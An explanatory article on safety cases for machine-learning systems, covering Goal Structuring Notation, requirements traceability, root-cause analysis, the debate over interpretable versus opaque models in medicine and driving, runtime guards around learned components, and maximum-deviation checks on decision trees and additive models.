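# White-box models and the tracing of machine-learning decisions to root causes in safety cases

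## What are safety cases, white-box models and root causes?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Manufacturers write safety cases for trains, aircraft, cars and medical devices, and in some of these industries a regulator must accept the argument before the product goes into service. Machine learning makes these arguments harder to write because a training procedure determines the model's behaviour, adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs fit a collection of examples. If the model later makes a bad decision, there may be no faulty line of code to find and no reason that a person can read. One proposed remedy is to use white-box models, whose decision procedure a person can follow. Another is to keep the unreadable model and develop methods for tracing its bad decisions to their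 causes. Both proposals take their vocabulary from safety engineering, where words like "trace" and "fault" have fairly exact meanings.

### From hazard to certificate

A hazard is a state of the system that might lead to an accident, such as a car holding its speed towards a person whom its sensors have missed. *Explainability First! Cousteauing the Depths of Neural Networks to Argue Safety* (Borg, 2019) describes how carmakers deal with hazards early in development. They list the hazards in a register, assess each one for probability, acceptability and controllability, and look for its root causes. Then they write safety requirements, which state what the system must do to stay safe even when something goes wrong. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires the absence of *unreasonable* risk rather than zero risk.

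The requirements become more specific as development goes on. Sahar Kokaly of General Motors Canada sets out the ISO 26262 sequence in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), a collection of workshop abstracts. Engineers derive safety goals from hazards, then refine the goals into functional requirements, technical requirements for particular components, and finally separate requirements for software and hardware. The evidence comes last, and can include test results, analyses, expert opinion, or model checking, in which a computer searches through a design's possible states. The safety case is an argument from this evidence back to the safety goals. Certification is an outside body's formal decision that the product meets the applicable rules.

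The amount of evidence a safety case needs depends partly on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the system has to work. It is easier to argue that a vehicle is safe on city streets in daylight than on all roads at all hours. The amount also depends on the assurance level, a grade that requires more evidence for components whose failure could do more harm. Aviation's levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

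### Drawing the argument

Long prose arguments hide their gaps, so many engineers draw them. The usual notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. A British practitioners' body, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, now maintains it, and the rules used here come from the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A small fragment for one claim about a car could have four elements:

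| Element | Shape | Text | Place in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The car brakes for pedestrians in its path | The claim at the top |
| Context C1 | Box with rounded ends | City streets, daylight, wet or dry, up to 50 km/h | States the conditions under which G1 holds |
| Goal G2 | Rectangle | The camera system detects pedestrians in time to stop | Supports G1 |
| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Report of track and road tests | Refers to the evidence for G2 |

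A solid arrowhead means "supported by" and a hollow one means "in context of". By drawing G2 as the only support for G1, the author claims that G2 is sufficient, so that the car brakes for pedestrians if the camera system detects them in time. This is false because the brakes also have to work, and a reviewer can easily see the gap in the diagram. The argument needs another goal about the brakes, and probably a strategy. In GSN, a strategy is a parallelogram between a goal and its supporting goals that explains the reasoning connecting them. If the author hasn't worked out the argument about the brakes yet, they can put a hollow diamond under that goal to mark it as undeveloped.

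The SCSC warns that GSN only documents an argument and does not establish its truth. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, complained that a top goal such as "the aircraft is acceptably safe" can lead authors towards a conclusion they have already assumed. He also complained that consultants' charts, some of them yards long, had become an end in themselves.

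### From requirement to code and back

In conventional software, much of the evidence under a diagram like this consists of documented links from each safety requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it, and back. This is called requirements traceability. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains that a trace is often just a comment that an engineer types by hand above a function, giving the number of a requirement. Most requirements are too general for this at first, so engineers break each high-level requirement into low-level ones that are precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

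The links have to run in both directions. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires project managers to keep links between requirements and hazards and, for the more demanding classes of software, from requirements through design to code. Following the links forward reveals requirements nobody has implemented. Following them backward reveals "orphans", pieces of design or code with no requirement behind them. Orphaned code may be harmless, but it may also do something nobody asked for. The project team must decide whether it needs each orphan and, if it does, write the missing requirement.

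Comments can be wrong, so aviation adds a check that does not rely on them, which NASA (2001) describes in a tutorial on airborne software. Engineers write tests from the requirements alone, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests executed. They must then explain any code that did not run. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may contain an unintended function. One of the tutorial's examples shows why requirements-based tests need this check. A programmer can implement a requirement to monitor a stop light by checking whether the red lamp is on, or by checking whether green and yellow are both off. The two versions give the same result for every working light but different results when all the lamps are dark, and the person who writes tests from the requirement does not know which version the programmer chose. For level A software, the tests must also exercise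 the individual conditions inside each decision in the code, and most of the tutorial explains the criterion for doing so.

### When the link ends in a neural network

Borg asked what happens when "a trace link from a safety requirement ends in a DNN" (a deep neural network). Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán had raised the problem two years earlier in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, using the requirement that a self-driving car stop for crossing pedestrians. Borg suggests that the link could point to the source code that calls a machine-learning library, the model, its architecture, its weights (the parameters set by training, often hundreds of millions of them), or individual training examples.

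A link to the library call or the architecture is accurate but nearly useless, because a network that detects cats could use the same ones. The weights hold what the network has learned about pedestrians, but a reviewer who opens the file sees only numbers. In 2018, Aravantinos and Diehl considered linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. They judged this feasible in theory but pointless in practice, because nobody could say what a particular neuron did. Measuring which code the tests executed does not help either, because one image runs practically all the code in a plain feed-forward network, and the network tells a pedestrian from a lamp post through its numerical values.

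For the training data, Aravantinos and Diehl suggest an intermediate document, a "domain coverage model", which splits a broad requirement such as "recognise obstacles in urban traffic" into situations like one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers then link each image to its situation. If thousands of images fall under one situation, it is too coarse to justify any of them, and if hardly any do, the split is too fine. The method is practical and would reveal, for example, that a training set contains no roundabouts. But it covers what the developers showed the network, which may differ from what the network learned. Aravantinos and Diehl printed with their paper a review from the SAFECOMP conference, which had rejected it. The reviewer objected that such links give no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirement.

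They also propose to trace the engineers' decisions. Each version of the network would link to the previous version and to a score showing that the change was an improvement. They concede that a developer could cheat by hiding every failed attempt and presenting the last version as the first.

One difficulty remains whichever end point is chosen. Engineers turn to neural networks when they cannot break a task into low-level requirements. If they could write down what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian, they could program the detector by hand. Aravantinos and Diehl attribute the missing requirements to the task, not the network, so a more readable model would not automatically supply them. Developers can still write other kinds of requirements. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life cycle, cites interviews by Vogelsang and Borg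 which found that requirements for learned systems must also cover training data, runtime data and model behaviour. The requirements on behaviour are thresholds, so Goal G2 in the fragment above would have to specify a detection rate, and the safety case would have to argue that the remaining misses are tolerable.

### Three records that share a name

Suppose that on a wet afternoon, inside its ODD, the car fails to brake for a person under a large umbrella. Investigators ask the manufacturer for traceability and could receive any of three records.

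Requirements traceability would show them which requirement the car violated, which component was supposed to satisfy it and which tests covered it.

A lineage record would show which data, labels, settings and training run produced this version of the model. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) divides lineage into the history of the data, from origin through every transformation, and the history of the model, including its architecture, versions, code and software libraries. Ordinary tools can keep such records. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a common arrangement pairs DVC, which ties each version of the code to the exact bytes of its input data, with MLflow, which logs the settings and results of each training run. For a safety case, the record must also show that the model in the car is the one that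 passed validation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) finds that research is moving from logs that anyone with access can edit towards cryptographic fingerprints, which change if a single byte of the data or model changes.

A decision trace records the inputs, intermediate results and rules that led to one output. In the umbrella example, it might include the camera frame, the detector's score of 0.2 for "pedestrian", the threshold of 0.5, and the planner's rule that an empty lane needs no braking. A person can follow every step of this trace except the most important one, in which the detector turns the frame into a score. The manufacturer can store the millions of intermediate values from that step, but they contain no rule that a person could check.

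The shared name causes confusion, because a supplier with a complete lineage record can truthfully advertise full traceability without knowing why the car drove on.

### Readable models and explanations of unreadable ones

A small decision tree is a white-box model: if there is an object in the lane, and it is nearer than the stopping distance, brake; otherwise carry on. An opaque model is one whose parameters people can inspect but whose decision procedure they cannot follow, and a large neural network is the standard case. Access to a network's weights therefore does not make it a white-box model. Nor does the word "tree" guarantee anything, since a tree with fifty thousand branches is legible line by line and hopeless as a whole. (White-box *testing*, which draws on the structure of the code, is another matter. NASA's tutorial avoids the phrase because it obscures the connection to requirements.)

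Ward's *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, calls a model "transparent" if it is simple enough for people to understand how it works. Ward adds that people may understand one level of a system but not another. For example, engineers may understand the training algorithm but not the model it produces.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A global explanation covers the whole model and is typically a simpler model fitted to its outputs. A local explanation covers a single decision, for instance by marking the pixels that most influenced it. A decision tree doesn't need a separate method because the tree itself is a global explanation, and the path an input takes through it is both a local explanation and a decision trace.

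The faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation is the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes. Suppose a heat map highlights a pedestrian when the network was really responding to the zebra crossing under the pedestrian's feet. The map reassures the engineers, but the car goes on to miss people who cross elsewhere. A simpler model that agrees with the network on 95 images out of 100 can also mislead, because it may reach the same answers in a different way, and the other five images may be the dangerous ones. An explanation can easily suit its audience without being faithful to the system's process, and Ward would have developers check for both.

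### Fault, error, failure, root cause

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. Many errors never cause a failure, because a redundant component makes up for them or the system never uses the bad value.

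In the umbrella example, suppose the labellers had instructions to skip anyone more than half hidden. People under large umbrellas then entered the training data as background. Training carried this fault into the weights, where it lay dormant until the first heavy rain activated it. The detector's score of 0.2 is the error. The detector fails when it sends the planner a list of objects without the pedestrian, and for the planner this failure is an external fault. The car as a whole fails only when it drives on, which a radar report of an obstacle in the lane might have prevented.

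A root cause is a cause whose removal would prevent the failure and others like it. Adding umbrella pictures to the training set might well cure this failure, but the labelling instruction would still keep people half hidden behind parked cars out of the data. Rewriting the instruction and relabelling the images would address both cases. The instruction may not be the only root cause. If it also governed the test images, the tests scored these misses as correct answers, and the safety case cited a pass rate that could not have revealed the problem. Avižienis and colleagues observe that failures often turn out to involve several coexisting faults. They also count it as a failure when a system does exactly what an inadequate specification demands, so the requirement to detect "pedestrians" may also be at fault if it left open whether half-hidden people count. Their word "adjudged" is apt because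 somebody has to decide how far back to trace the cause. An engineer with authority over only the model will probably stop at the training set, while an accident investigator can ask who wrote and approved the labelling instructions.

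## Does a safety case need a model that people can read?

Engineers can support a claim that a system is safe with test results or with an explanation of how the system works. For conventional software, they use both. With an opaque model, they have mostly test results, so whether they need a readable model depends partly on how much testing can establish.

### What testing alone can establish

Suppose that a system has the same small chance *p* of failing on every trial, and that the trials are independent. It then gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

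(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. A hospital that tries a model on 3,000 patients without a failure can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than one patient in 1,000.

Aviation needs much more testing because its customary target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion hours, and 3/*n* reaches that level only when *n* is 3 billion failure-free hours. Running day and night, one vehicle would need about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of 10,000 would need about 34 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use a more lenient rule that a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has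 roughly an even chance of running for another *n*. Even under this rule, it would take about a billion hours of failure-free testing to show a roughly even chance of another billion hours without failure.

The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those of use and that the system stays the same. If a manufacturer retrains its pedestrian detector, it has, strictly speaking, a new detector with no test history.

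Makers of conventional flight software don't run it for 3 billion hours either. They supplement testing with evidence from reading the software, such as design reviews and requirements traceability. A large neural network has no equivalent text to read.

### Reading a model before and after an accident

Readability could help both before and after a system causes harm. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, distinguish between understanding a system prospectively, to predict and prevent harm, and understanding it retrospectively, to find out what went wrong and why. If engineers working on the car that failed to brake for a person under an umbrella had been able to read in the detector's rules that a pedestrian must have a visible head and shoulders, they would have known that umbrellas were a problem before the company sold any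 cars. After the accident, an investigator with the same rules could have checked which condition the person did not meet.

To prevent accidents, engineers need a global account of the model, because they have to reason about inputs that haven't occurred yet. An investigator can often manage with a local account of one decision. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* contrasts a project that must explain accidents for legal reasons with one in which no accident is permissible, so prediction comes first. Prediction is also more important in a safety case, which has to justify putting the system into service. Understanding past decisions matters to the argument mainly when the developer promises to learn from incidents and correct the system.

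Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for white-box models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, rather than attach explanations to models they can't. An explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and its users don't know which. It also adds work when something breaks, because engineers have to troubleshoot the explanation as well as the model. If the explanation of a bad decision looks absurd, they first have to find out whether the model is absurd or only the explanation.

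Rudin expects much of what people find by reading a model to be bad data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained far more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining the model.

She also objects to models that need too many inputs. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130. If 1% of inputs are entered incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a rule with three inputs.

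Rudin's medical example shows the value of looking inside models by some means, which is a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. A neural network for X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images to indicate the type of machine. Staff take portable machines to patients who are too ill to move, so the word can predict illness without being a sign of any disease. This is clearly dangerous, since the model may fail in a hospital that labels its images differently. But the researchers caught the problem in an opaque network, and Rudin grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed it.

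Some of Rudin's other examples concern secrecy. During the 2018 California wildfires, BreezoMeter's proprietary model rated dangerously bad air as good, and Rudin expects that outsiders will never learn why. COMPAS would apparently be readable if its owner published it, but publishing a large neural network would not make it readable.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under a milder version, developers would only have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In a safety case, the stricter rule would become a separate goal, "no readable model does this job as well", and the developer would need to show a serious attempt at building one. Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and more of the experts' time, that many organisations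 lack the staff to build them, and that a rule applied too broadly could keep companies out of useful work. She had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but she had worked mainly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, often with tables of meaningful variables, and the accuracy of readable models depends heavily on the kind of data.

### An argument that a model is readable enough

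Ward and Habli ask whether a particular audience can understand enough of the system for a particular purpose, which is a narrower question than Rudin's. They turn it into a GSN pattern, a reusable argument with blanks for the developer to fill in. The top goal is that the {ML model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}. To support it, the developer has to argue that the method, context and format are right.

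A developer may choose either a white-box model or a post-hoc technique, as long as it supplies the kind of explanation the project needs and that explanation is faithful enough to the model. The explanation also has to suit its context, which includes the time, setting and audience. A diagnostic tool may need to give doctors an explanation with every diagnosis, whereas a self-driving car may need to provide one only after an incident. An explanation that engineers can produce only in their laboratory is no use to a doctor in the clinic. The format is right if the audience can understand the explanation. The developer needs separate evidence that the explanations are faithful and that users are satisfied with them.

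They apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that looks for disease in scans of the retina. One neural network turns the scan into a tissue map, which marks out the different tissues in the image. A second network takes the map and produces a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Nobody has interpreted either network. Ward and Habli nevertheless claim transparency for the system's logic, because retinal clinicians work in the same order, first identifying the tissues and then making the diagnosis. Their filled-in argument runs roughly as follows:

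| Part of the pattern | What the retinal argument claims |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The two-network system is sufficiently interpretable, meaning that its overall logic is transparent |
| Right method | The system follows the clinicians' own procedure, and the map lets them understand its decisions |
| Right context | Retinal clinicians get the map in the clinic, alongside each diagnosis |
| Right format | The map is something clinicians already know how to use |

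The map gives clinicians an intermediate result to check. They can compare it with the scan to see whether the first network has mislabelled any tissue, then judge whether the diagnosis fits the retina shown on the map. If the diagnosis is wrong, the fault is probably in the first network if the map contains an error, and in the second if it doesn't. Since the second network receives only the map, a stray word like "portable" could influence the diagnosis only by changing the map, where a clinician might notice the error.

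Both conversions remain opaque. Clinicians cannot find out why the first network marked a patch as one tissue rather than another, or which feature of the map led the second network to its referral. The second network might respond to a pattern that no clinician would use and still agree with clinicians on every test case. Ward and Habli call their method faithful by definition because, they say, the system's logic is its own explanation. This is true of the order of the steps, but it doesn't justify the further claim that clinicians can understand the decisions, because each decision happens inside a network. The map is therefore more useful for checking a current patient's result than for predicting how the system will handle an unusual eye in the future.

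The evidence at the bottom of the diagram is the map and the structure of the system. The argument would be stronger with a study showing that clinicians who saw the map caught more of the system's mistakes than clinicians who didn't, but a study might not find this. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that practitioners may put unwarranted confidence in models that highlight explainability, and seem less able to identify and correct major errors when they use them.

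### Explanations in a clinical safety argument

Habli and three colleagues later tried out explanations as evidence in a fuller safety argument, in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022). They built a model to predict when a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator. If staff remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia.

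The researchers compared six kinds of model on the same hospital records, using a score where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect discrimination gets 1. A convolutional neural network scored highest, at 0.923. The best readable model, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.827, and a decision tree scored 0.808. Being harder to read did not guarantee a higher score, since a simpler neural network (0.784) and a random forest, which combines many trees (0.748), both scored below the single tree.

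Jia and colleagues chose the convolutional network. Their safety argument includes the goal of showing that they considered the trade-off between performance and explainability, with these scores as evidence. This is close to what Rudin's milder rule would require. She might still object to the comparison, because she has criticized comparing modern deep learning with a tree algorithm from 1984, and comparing models on a fixed dataset, which leaves no chance to improve the data.

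Post-hoc explanations appear at three places further down the argument, one of which supports a decision about the training data. Some patients in the records had needed the tube again within 48 hours, possibly because staff had removed it too soon, and a model trained on their data might also recommend removing it too soon. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. They then used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test case would change if a given training example counted for slightly more. Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from the patients who had needed the tube again. Among the most influential examples from that group, more were harmful than helpful, so the researchers left the group out.

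Another explanation supports the goal that the network has learned valid clinical associations. The researchers scored each input by its contribution to the predictions, averaged over the whole dataset. The patient's level of sedation scored highest, followed by the oxygen fraction and the ventilator's mode. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Clinicians found the ranking sensible, and several of the top inputs also appear in a published checklist for weaning patients from ventilators.

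The evidence for the robustness goal comes from counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient's record that reverse the prediction. For a 78-year-old woman who the network predicted should stay on the ventilator, each of the three counterfactuals changed at least five features. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that a small disturbance would not reverse the prediction. They also mark the goal as unfinished, because one patient is not enough. Testing more patients would still leave some doubt, because the search may have missed counterfactuals that change fewer features.

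These explanations give some assurance that the network reached its score of 0.923 by using sedation and oxygen levels and not, say, a quirk in the hospital's record-keeping. The assurance is limited because the ranking is an average, which could hide a small group of patients for whom the network relies on something irrelevant. A more basic weakness is that the safety requirement calls for a "timely" prediction without specifying a number of minutes or hours, so neither a test nor an explanation can show that the network meets it. Jia and colleagues leave the goals about data quality and software correctness undeveloped, and conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. Hospitals will often need clinical trials as well.

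### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

If hospitals need a trial anyway, perhaps they can do without the explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argues along these lines, and *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes straightforward uses of opaque medical AI, treats his argument as the best objection to its own position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades though researchers still cannot explain its effect. In both cases, patients benefited because doctors had good evidence that the treatment worked.

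London thinks that medical theories are often less reliable than the results of rigorous tests. For years surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Similarly, a readable model's rules can be clear and make sense to doctors but still be wrong about the disease. If a hospital chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one, some patients will receive a wrong diagnosis that the opaque model would have got right.

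One reply is that a trial is weaker evidence about a model than about a drug. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents London's argument alongside a rebuttal of this kind. Researchers often claim that a drug's measured effect carries over from the trial to ordinary practice, but a model's performance can drop sharply in another hospital in the same city because the patients or equipment differ. London's supporters could answer that each hospital should run its own test. By the 3/*n* rule, a hospital needs 3,000 local cases without a failure to lower the bound on the model's failure rate to one in 1,000, which is practical for a common scan but not for a rare disease. The hospital would also have to notice when its patients or machines changed. A readable model could help here if staff could see from it which inputs to watch.

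Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs for another reason. They argue that hospitals already demand different levels of understanding for different tools, and that only specialists may operate a radiography machine because the operator has to control the ways it can fail. This is a fair argument for training, but it doesn't establish the need for a white-box model. A radiographer needs to know when the machine produces bad images, and staff could learn the equivalent facts about an opaque model from thorough tests.

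They argue more convincingly that developers don't have to choose, as London implies, between testing a model and explaining it. An explanation may save them a slow and expensive trial by showing that the model obviously relies on the wrong thing. Cinà and colleagues suggest discarding clinically implausible models before a trial. London's history of failed theories is a reason for caution even here, because an implausible pattern occasionally turns out to be real. But developers risk less by investigating a strange rule, which takes some time, than by accepting a sensible-looking one without a trial, which repeats the surgeons' mistake. Being able to read a model is therefore much more useful for finding reasons to doubt it than for showing that it works.

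London's argument also depends on a trial being able to measure the failure rate. Doctors can count how often a diagnostic model errs because it errs fairly often and they later learn the right diagnosis for many patients. An airline cannot run a comparable trial for a failure that must happen less than once in a billion hours.

### Guards around an unread model

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the assurance of critical systems, agree that tests are not enough to support the safety argument for such systems, but they don't ask for a readable model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that engineers should pursue "safe use of AI" instead of trying to build "safe AI". They would treat the learned component as an untrusted black box and have a separate guard monitor it while the system runs and intervene if it detects danger. The safety case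 then relies mainly on the guard and on the arrangement of the whole system.

A hypothetical example shows the appeal of adding an independent guard to a car's learned driver. Suppose the driver makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the guard misses one such mistake in 100,000. An accident requires both failures, so it happens once in a billion hours. Testers can establish the driver's rate with 30,000 failure-free hours, which is a manageable amount of testing.

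The guard's rate is harder to establish, because the guard has to catch 300,000 dangerous mistakes in a row. If these arise on the road once every 10,000 hours, waiting for them would take 3 billion hours, and the guard would save the testers no testing. They must either stage the mistakes and argue that these resemble real ones, or show from the guard's design that it will catch them. The second option requires a guard that people can read. Bloomfield and Rushby state explicitly that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works. Like Rudin, they want something readable, but they would put it in a small component next to the model.

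In the umbrella case, the guard could be a few lines of code that brake the car whenever the radar reports an object in the lane closer than the stopping distance. An engineer can read and verify this rule. But the car would also brake for harmless radar echoes, such as those from metal drain covers. The guard needs its own perception to tell a drain cover from a person, and that usually means another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this weakness, and their later paper allows guards to use machine learning, provided they are diverse from the component they check.

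Diversity is difficult to demonstrate. If the makers of both models followed the same labelling instruction and skipped half-hidden people, both models may miss the person under the umbrella, even though one uses a camera and the other a radar. If just one in 100 of the learned driver's dangerous mistakes occurs in conditions that also defeat the guard, the accident rate rises to about one in a million hours, a thousand times the target. Reviewers might find the shared instruction in a lineage record without reading either model, but the record wouldn't help them find a weakness that the two models had learned separately from different data.

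A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and the ventilator model has no harmless default because keeping the tube in and taking it out both carry risks. In a hospital the guard is often a doctor, who needs something to check. The best argument for the retinal system's tissue map is that it gives the doctor a result to compare with the scan, which a diagnosis alone would not.

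Bloomfield and Rushby see a similar role for explanations, as outputs that another component can check. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A short conventional program can confirm that a planned route never crosses a known obstacle, however the planner found the route, although the check relies on the list of obstacles being correct.

The approach is weakest for large language models, which people use for almost any task that can be done at a computer. It is hard to specify a correct answer to such tasks, let alone write a short program that recognises one. Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that these systems cannot be dependable without checking, but they expect the checking to involve more AI. If the model and its guard are both opaque, the safety case depends on the claim that they rarely fail together. The developers could try to support that claim by testing the pair,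 but demonstrating a very low failure rate would again require billions of hours. Alternatively, they could try to find out what each has learned.

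## Which models can be read in full, and what can be proved about them?

People can understand some trained models just by reading them, because the whole model is a short list of conditions or a page of curves. The main families are decision trees, rule lists and generalized additive models, which are readable when small. Their simple structure also lets a computer prove facts about every input in a stated range, including untested ones.

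### Reading a decision off the model

A decision tree is a set of nested questions, each about one input. The reader starts at the top, answers each question for the case at hand, and ends at a leaf, which holds the output. Each leaf gives the same output for a whole box of inputs, for example every speed up to 15 m/s combined with every distance up to 20 m.

A rule list is an ordered set of if-then rules ending with a default. The first rule that fits the case decides it, so a rule read alone can mislead. For example, if the fifth rule approves every applicant with an income above 40,000, it applies only to applicants who matched none of the first four rules. When each rule has a single condition, the list is a tree that branches on one side, so proof methods for trees also work on it.

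A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *g*⁻¹( *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ) )

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the inputs, *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the curves, and *g* is the link function, which sets the scale on which the curves add. In a yes-or-no task, the sum is usually the log-odds of "yes", and *g*⁻¹ turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)). Suppose a mortgage model has only three inputs. An applicant scores +1.2 on the curve for preapproval requests, +0.3 on the curve for the size of the loan relative to the house, and −2.0 on the curve for debts. The sum is −0.5, which gives a 38% probability of approval, and the reader can see that the debts brought it below 50%.

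The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from tiny decision trees. Training cycles repeatedly through the inputs, adding trees that each use only one input, and the trees for each input add up to a step-shaped curve. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites experiments in which such curves generally performed better than other kinds. Many EBMs also include a few terms that depend on two inputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that these terms raise accuracy substantially and that GAMs are highly interpretable only if they are simple enough. Experts can object to a curve that looks wrong, as they did when a pneumonia model scored asthma as protective.

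### The largest disagreement with a trusted model

A reviewer who has read a model still has to judge whether it is safe. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn part of this judgement into a calculation. They compare the model *f* with a reference model *f*₀ that experts already trust, and look for the input on which the two differ most:

maximum deviation = max *D*( *f*(*x*), *f*₀(*x*) ), over all *x* in *C*

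*D* measures the distance between the two outputs. *C*, the certification set, should contain every input the model could receive, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. For a car, the ODD would determine *C*. The reference could be a credit score that lenders have used for decades, a small tree that process engineers have checked, or the version of a medical device that the regulator has approved.

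If both models are trees, a computer can find the exact largest difference between their outputs on the certification set *C*. Each tree's output is constant within a leaf, so the difference is constant wherever a leaf of one tree overlaps a leaf of the other. The computer lists the overlapping pairs that contain inputs from *C*, calculates the difference for each, and takes the largest. Two trees with 50 leaves each have at most 2,500 such pairs.

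A computer can find an additive model's largest deviation from a reference by searching each curve separately. If the reference has a constant output, the deviation is largest where the model's output is highest or lowest. Each curve depends on only one input, so if the inputs can vary independently, the highest possible sum is the sum of the curves' highest points. Twenty inputs with ten steps on each curve allow 10²⁰ combinations, but the computer has to check only 200 steps. If the reference is a tree, the computer repeats the search inside each leaf.

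This shortcut does not work reliably with two-input terms. Two terms that share an input may peak at different values of it, and adding their peaks then gives only an upper limit. Wei and colleagues therefore leave two-input terms out of their EBMs.

### A braking tree, checked leaf by leaf

In this example, a small decision tree sets a car's braking, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), using the speed *v* (0 to 30 m/s) and the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle (0 to 100 m). A reference formula sets the braking to 1 when *d* is at most *v*²/14 and to 0 otherwise. A car needs a distance of *v*²/14 to stop if full braking slows it by 7 m/s every second. The braking shortfall *D* is how much less the tree brakes than the reference.

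The reference has a curved boundary, so it has no box-shaped leaves to compare. But stopping distance grows with speed, so an engineer can tell whether the reference ever brakes within a leaf by checking only the corner with the highest speed and the shortest distance.

| Leaf | Tree's braking | Where the reference brakes fully | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* ≤ 15, *d* ≤ 20 | 0.8 | Up to 16.1 m at 15 m/s, less at lower speeds | 0.2 |
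| *v* ≤ 15, *d* > 20 | 0 | Nowhere, since 16.1 m is less than 20 m | 0 |
| *v* > 15, *d* ≤ 40 | 1.0 | In part of the leaf, but the tree already brakes fully | 0 |
| *v* > 15, *d* > 40 | 0.1 | Where *v*²/14 > 40, so above about 23.7 m/s | 0.9 |

The worst shortfall is 0.9, in the last leaf. At 30 m/s with an obstacle 60 m ahead, the car hardly slows for the first 20 m, then brakes fully and hits the obstacle at about 64 km/h. The engineer can see from the tree that the 40 m threshold is too short for high speeds. Raising it to 65 m removes the problem, because the reference never brakes for anything more than 64.3 m away.

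Random tests would also have found this fault, since it covers about 2.5% of the certification set, but they could not have ruled out a larger shortfall elsewhere. The result also depends on the choice of *D*. If *D* had counted excess braking too, the maximum would have been 1.0, from the third leaf, where a car doing 16 m/s brakes fully for an obstacle 40 m away. That is a fault too, but it would have hidden the more dangerous one.

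### What the comparison found in real data

Wei and colleagues tried the method on American mortgage applications from 2018, with an eight-leaf tree as the trusted reference and an EBM as its possible replacement. The EBM's predicted probability of approval exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debt payments were more than 52% of their income. The tree gave these applicants a low probability of approval, while the EBM gave a lot of weight to their preapproval requests. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might agree with the tree.

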